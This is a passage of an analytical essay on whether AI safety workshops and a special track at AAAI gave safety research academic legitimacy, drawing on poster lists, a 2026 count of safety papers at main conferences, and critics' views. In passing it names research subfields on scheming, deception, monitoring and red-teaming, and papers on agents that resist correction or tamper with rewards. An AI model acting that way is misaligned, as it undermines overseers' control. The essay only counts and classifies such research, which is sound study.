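### If a shared vocabulary was the aim

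A defender of the 2022 workshop could accept nearly all of this and reply that it was never meant to steer research. According to the official description on the NeurIPS page, the workshop was to "bring together researchers from machine learning communities" to focus on the four areas. A common set of headings might help researchers in different specialties notice that they share a problem. On that view, work that was already under way does not count against the workshop, because the organisers needed researchers who had work to bring.

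That is a fair defence of the workshop, and the list of posters supports it, at least as far as getting people onto one programme. It defends the agenda less completely. Hendrycks and colleagues complained that researchers accept the importance of safety but often can't tell "what problems to prioritize", and they presented their paper as a roadmap. If researchers all keep working on the problems they had already chosen, the roadmap has not served its purpose, even if they get on well when they meet.

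It is also doubtful how much vocabulary the authors shared, since they used "alignment" in different senses. Perez and Ribeiro used it for a tool that attacks language models, and Zhou and colleagues used it for writing better prompts. Andreea Bobu and colleagues used it to mean that a robot should represent a task the same way as the person teaching it. For Kierans, Hazan and Dori-Hacohen, misalignment can exist between any agents with conflicting goals, including companies and countries. Only some of these uses fit the definition in the call.

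## What the workshops did for the academic standing of safety research

A line of work has academic legitimacy when reviewers, conferences and researchers outside the group that began it treat it as normal research. For the safety workshops, evidence of this can come from conferences' decisions to host them, the review and publication of their papers, the people who organised them or spoke at them, and what happened to the papers afterwards, including acceptance at a main conference. Such acceptance is the hardest of these to get and to trace.

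### Selection and publication

NeurIPS accepted about three in five workshop proposals in 2022, so a single acceptance is weak evidence of academic standing. SafeAI's record is somewhat stronger evidence, because AAAI hosted it every year from 2019 to 2023. Those five decisions were probably not independent, since a workshop that drew an audience the year before is easier to justify than a new one. Conferences still accept new safety workshops, such as the *1st IJCAI Workshop on Safe Physical AI*, which ran for two days in Bremen in August 2026.

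Archival publication at SafeAI seems a weaker sign of academic standing than the term suggests, judging by how the organisers described it to authors in 2022. They said the CEUR proceedings were archival only in the sense that nobody could remove a paper once it was out, and called CEUR "similar to arxiv", the public server where researchers post papers without peer review. This undersold the proceedings, since two or three reviewers read each SafeAI paper, but the organisers were probably trying to reassure people who feared that a CEUR paper would stop them from publishing the work elsewhere. They also pointed out that authors kept their copyright and could opt out. They would hardly have needed to offer these reassurances if the proceedings had carried much prestige.

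Reviewing was also fast. Papers were due on 19 November 2021, and authors heard back 17 days later, on 6 December. A reviewer could catch an obvious mistake in that time, but authors then had only nine days to submit final versions, by 15 December, which is too short for most new experiments. The 2022 NeurIPS workshop had no proceedings.

Safety research may not have needed archival publication to be taken seriously. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review of the academic literature, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) began part of their search from 11 papers they considered highly influential. One was *Concrete Problems*, which they cite as a preprint.

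### Established names

Five of SafeAI's nine organisers in 2022 worked at universities in Valencia, Hong Kong, Liverpool, Cambridge and York. The others came from CEA LIST, Lockheed Martin, the Future of Life Institute and ECSEL, a European partnership that funds electronics research. Most of the organisers had reputations in fields unconnected to worries about human extinction. Their reputations made SafeAI look respectable to engineers, but this is weak evidence about the standing of alignment research, because few of the papers were about alignment.

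The 2022 NeurIPS workshop gave each of its six invited speakers half an hour and invited them all to a closing panel of almost an hour. Some of the poster authors were prominent academics too. According to NeurIPS, Stuart Russell and Sergey Levine co-wrote the attack on KataGo with eight others, Avrim Blum co-wrote a poster on defending image classifiers against patches, and Thorsten Joachims co-wrote the one on costly feedback. Russell had been writing about the dangers of AI for years, so his participation is weak evidence that the word "safety" didn't put academics off. Blum's and Joachims's participation is better evidence, although senior co-authors often leave the choice of workshop to a student.

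It is doubtful how much a speaker's reputation improves the standing of a workshop's subject. Sharon Li's talk on distribution shifts would have fitted just as well at that year's NeurIPS workshop on distribution shifts. The talk might have convinced some listeners that distribution shifts matter for safety, but that claim was never very controversial.

### Where the 2022 posters went

NeurIPS's list of the 133 posters doesn't give their later venues, so the share that reached a main conference is unknown. At least one poster, an interview study on safety engineering methods by Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues, became a full publication. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite it under the same title as an 18-page publication from 2023, without naming the venue. They also cite a second 2023 paper led by Rismani, which applied safety engineering to the development of text-to-image systems. The interview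 study fitted none of the four areas in *Unsolved Problems*, so its success isn't evidence of that agenda's standing.

A proper count would need a sample chosen in advance, such as the 13 posters used earlier to look for citations, though preferably much larger. It would also require searching by author, since titles change.

Even a high rate of later acceptance would be hard to interpret, because some workshop papers were rejected from main conferences and would have been resubmitted anyway. Their eventual success would show only that the workshop attracted competent machine learning research. It would be more informative to track the alignment posters and compare them with similar papers that never went through a safety workshop.

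Main conferences had accepted this kind of work before. The 11 papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh started from include one by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell on inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour, presented at ICML in 2000, and *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, by Hendrycks and others, from ICLR 2021. So reviewers were already willing to accept technical papers on alignment before the 2022 workshop, but there were very few such papers.

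### Safety papers at the main conferences

A project completed in 2026 measured how few. It used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to read the title and abstract of every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019, 55,794 in all. The model put each paper into one of four classes:

- AI safety, limited to work on the most advanced systems and on misalignment;
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability;
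- ethics and fairness;
- general capabilities.

The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields and used a seven-point rubric to score how central safety was to the paper. It found 2,328 safety papers, or 4.2 per cent.

| Year | Safety share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
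| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers grew more than a hundredfold, but the conferences also grew more than fourfold, so a fairer measure is safety's share of papers, which rose about 25-fold. The 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS, which meets in December. The three conferences have similar shares, so the 8.3 per cent is probably close to the full-year figure, but the count of 999 will rise.

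These figures cover a narrower field than the workshops did. For 2022, the model identified 48 safety papers at three main conferences, while a single online workshop accepted 133 posters. Much of the difference must come from the definition, since nearly half of the posters were on robustness and the project put general reliability work in a separate class. The narrow definition is more useful for judging academic standing, because ordinary robustness research had no trouble getting into main conferences.

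Adversarial robustness was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Over all eight years, there were 657 papers on interpretability, 457 on training methods for alignment, 298 on adversarial robustness, and 286 on red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its faults). Work on dangerous capabilities (55 papers), monitoring (53), and scheming and deception (34) grew from almost nothing.

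"Scalable oversight", a name from *Concrete Problems*, is now a subfield with 164 papers. None of the 17 subfields matches systemic safety, the most distinctive area of *Unsolved Problems*. The nearest are policy and governance, with 26 papers, and strategy and forecasting, with eight. The figures therefore can't show whether machine learning researchers eventually took up cyberdefence.

The project acknowledges that the line between safety and neighbouring classes is blurred, and that main conferences leave out much safety work, including workshop papers and preprints. Because the language model read only titles and abstracts, it could also miss a 2019 paper that studied the same thing as a 2026 safety paper but used none of the words that would lead it to call the work safety. If authors have since learned to use those words, some of the growth is relabelling. Relabelling could account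 for part of the 25-fold rise, though it would take a great deal to produce all of it. The project published its prompts and the model's reasoning for every paper, so others can check the classifications.

### Who writes them

The project also looked at who was behind the safety papers. It searched the first page and acknowledgements of each paper for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and the language model then checked whether each hit was an affiliation, a thank-you or a passing mention. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a tie. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16 per cent. (The other 45 safety papers that year were missing because their titles had changed.)

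The number of papers without a known tie went from four to 804. This is the best available evidence that safety research has become normal among people who had no part in starting it. It is much better evidence than any of the workshops provides, because these papers went through full review and competed with all other submissions for a place.

The 2019 share is based on only nine papers, so one paper more or less changes it by 11 points. The 2026 figure is a lower bound, because the search missed organisations that weren't on the list and credits hidden in an appendix. A paper without a known tie may also come from someone who learned the subject at a workshop or from a safety newsletter, so work from outside the tracked organisations may still have been influenced by them. That wouldn't count against the field's legitimacy, because a field has to recruit outsiders somehow.

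Insiders are also still involved. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51. Open Philanthropy is credited in 120, far more than any other charitable funder.

### Why the timing doesn't settle the cause

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nine days before the NeurIPS safety workshop. Any increase in safety papers after the workshop therefore also came after ChatGPT, which received more publicity. The biggest proportional jump came between 2023 and 2024, when the share of safety papers rose from 1.5 to 4.2 per cent. A delay of about a year is roughly what one would expect if people changed projects in response to either event and then wrote up the results, so the timing fits both explanations equally well.

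If anything, the mix of subfields suggests that ChatGPT had more influence than the workshops. Alignment training, red-teaming and safeguards together make up 40 per cent of the safety papers, and most of that work presumably concerns language models. In 2022 the workshop's largest group of posters was about attacks on trained models, many of them image classifiers. The workshops are more likely to have influenced interpretability, which was on the organisers' list and became the largest subfield the following year, but it also became more attractive once poorly understood models were in wide use.

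*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes how the FTX Future Fund gave large sums in 2022 to organisations and people worried about the long-term future, before its parent company went bankrupt. Within a year, according to the paper, existential risk from AI was regularly in the news, and policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic were asking this community for solutions. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a short statement on AI risk that newspapers covered widely.

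More data would not fully separate these causes, because some of the same people and funds contributed to several of them. Hendrycks, for example, was involved in both the workshop and the Center for AI Safety, and had received support from Open Philanthropy. If a funder pays for fellowships and the fellows then run workshops, the effects of the grant and the workshop can't be neatly separated.

The workshops' effect is no easier to identify in the earlier years. The share tripled between 2019 and 2022, when SafeAI, AISafety and the first machine learning workshops were meeting, but that amounts to 39 more papers a year. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also found that publications on AI safety had been growing since 2016, three years before SafeAI began. They assume that the spread of deep learning was part of the reason. *Concrete Problems* also appeared in 2016, so the timing doesn't show what caused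 that growth either.

One feasible test would be to match the names on the 133 posters against those on the 2,328 main-conference papers. If many people had their first safety paper at the workshop and then kept publishing on safety, the workshop might have been their way into the field. The test would have to account for the fact that people who submit to a safety workshop are already interested in safety.

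### AAAI's special track

AAAI went further than hosting a workshop. According to its *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI*, the 2023 conference had a new track for safety papers within the main programme. Authors followed the ordinary submission procedure for technical papers but selected the special track. The organisers expected fundamental contributions that could also handle the complexity and uncertainty of real applications. For an academic, a paper in this track counts for more than one at SafeAI, a workshop at the same conference.

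The track accepted safety as an engineering problem. Its nine listed topics include safe learning and control, decisions under uncertainty, robustness to distribution shifts, formal methods, verification during operation, and safe interaction between people and machines. Several are close to SafeAI's topics, but the list omits those that SafeAI shared with alignment writing: reward hacking, side effects, corrigibility, scalable oversight and artificial general intelligence. AAAI did invite work that uses AI to make other critical systems safer, which is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues called systemic safety.

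SafeAI, which had met at AAAI four times by 2022, may have shown the conference's organisers that there was enough interest for the track, but its influence is uncertain. None of the track's three co-chairs, from MIT, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon, was among SafeAI's nine organisers in 2022, and the track's call doesn't mention the workshop. Researchers in robotics and control theory had long wanted guarantees of safe behaviour, and two of the co-chairs' keywords, safe control and formal methods, come directly from those fields.

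### Whether a community lent itself standing

Some sociologists and philosophers are more critical of the growth of safety research. Ahmed and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (roughly, the view that effects on the far future matter enormously) have become a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They say four activities sustain it and reinforce each other: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

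They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student reading group and follows online discussions about how to do the most good. These persuade the student to choose a career in reducing risks from AI. The student takes a job at a technology company building language models and reads safety papers on the community's forums in the evenings. The student then notices that the community that influenced these choices is also shaping what companies, universities and governments think about AI.

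The 2022 NeurIPS workshop combined two of the four activities, research papers and a prize competition, although workshops themselves aren't on the list. According to this account, the prizes paid outsiders to work on the community's question, and the NeurIPS name then made their answers look like ordinary scholarship.

This view has some merit, but the posters contain little of the research that the workshop was supposedly making respectable. Only one abstract mentions existential risk, and 62 of the 133 posters are on robustness. A critic could reply that the robustness papers helped by making the meeting look normal to conference chairs who had read a description about reliability. Even then, the unconventional research would have had to gain standing from the conventional research, and the posters offer little evidence of how much it gained.

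Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* goes further, arguing that this epistemic culture drives much of today's research and policymaking. If "drives" means employing or funding the authors, the 16 per cent of main-conference safety papers with a known tie in 2026 counts against the claim for research at those conferences. The claim is more plausible if "drives" means supplying the problems and the vocabulary, but that is much harder to test, for the same reasons it is hard to tell whether anyone took up an agenda.

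Critics of the field have since organised their own meeting, the 1st Critical AI Safety Workshop, in Copenhagen on 1 and 2 October 2026. In their call for papers, the organisers complain that AI safety gained money and institutional power before settling the basic standards of a discipline. They say that definitions of artificial general intelligence vary, that experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ so widely as to be meaningless, and that researchers still publish on forums without peer review. They also object that the field is centred on a white, male, Western elite, and ask whether it is an ideology, how it recruits and how its funders make decisions.

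The Center for Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence's *1st Workshop on Critical AI Safety* lists Ahmed as the opening keynote speaker. Meridian Monthy of Cambridge had a talk on the AI safety community and "legitimacy infrastructure", a term that could also describe conference workshops. The Carlsberg Foundation's *Critical AI Safety Workshop* (2026) records a grant of 66,000 Danish kroner for the event, roughly a tenth of what the 2022 NeurIPS workshop offered in prizes. So the critics also used foundation money, a call for papers and well-known speakers to build up their subject. One such meeting doesn't show that academics in general agree with them, and the same caution applies to the safety workshops.

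The complaint about peer review doesn't fit the workshops well, because SafeAI and the NeurIPS workshop tried to get safety papers out of forums and in front of reviewers who might not share the authors' assumptions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers worried about existential risk as having built their own intellectual ecosystem, perhaps losing some of academia's strengths. If this insularity is the problem, workshops at academic conferences are a step towards fixing it, though a small one when review is completed in 17 days.

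### The reply that safety was always broader

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh object to the idea that AI safety belongs to people worried about extinction. They think this association keeps out researchers who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and makes people who reject predictions of catastrophe resist safety measures generally.

To see what the field does, they searched two academic databases for papers that combined AI terms with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers found by following references from the 11 influential ones. They then removed papers that had no clear safety motivation or whose results applied only to one narrow use, which left 383 of 2,783. The search closed on 1 November 2023.

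Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers by type of risk, building on DeepMind's scheme, which the organisers of the 2019 ICLR workshop had also used. The largest group covered noise and outliers, where models fail on messy or unusual data. Then came lack of monitoring, badly specified systems, lack of control, unsafe exploration, adversarial attacks and distributions that change over time. The smallest group, "undesirable behaviour", contained the papers on agents that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards, and the few that discuss existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues older work on the safety of aircraft, medicines and power stations.

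Some of this result was bound to follow from their method. Most papers with "robust" in the abstract are about noise or attacks, and the databases leave out the forums where people worried about extinction do much of their writing. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they excluded forums and only partly covered preprints. But peer-reviewed papers are the right ones to count when judging academic standing, and their review is good evidence that a broad kind of safety research already had that standing by 2023.

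The field's breadth is not an answer to Ahmed and colleagues, because one group within a broad field can still have most of the money and the attention of governments. The breadth may even help that group, since every respectable paper on noisy data makes the word "safety" sound more established. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh would presumably prefer engineers to bring their standards to the discussion of extreme risks instead, and they say explicitly that they don't want to diminish that discussion.

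Which work counts as safety research depends on the definition. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple one, under which a project is AI safety research if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm caused by AI systems. They argue that this conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. Under this definition, the five privacy posters that fitted none of the four areas in 2022 would clearly have counted as safety research, and so would many of the fairness papers that went to the neighbouring workshop on the same day.
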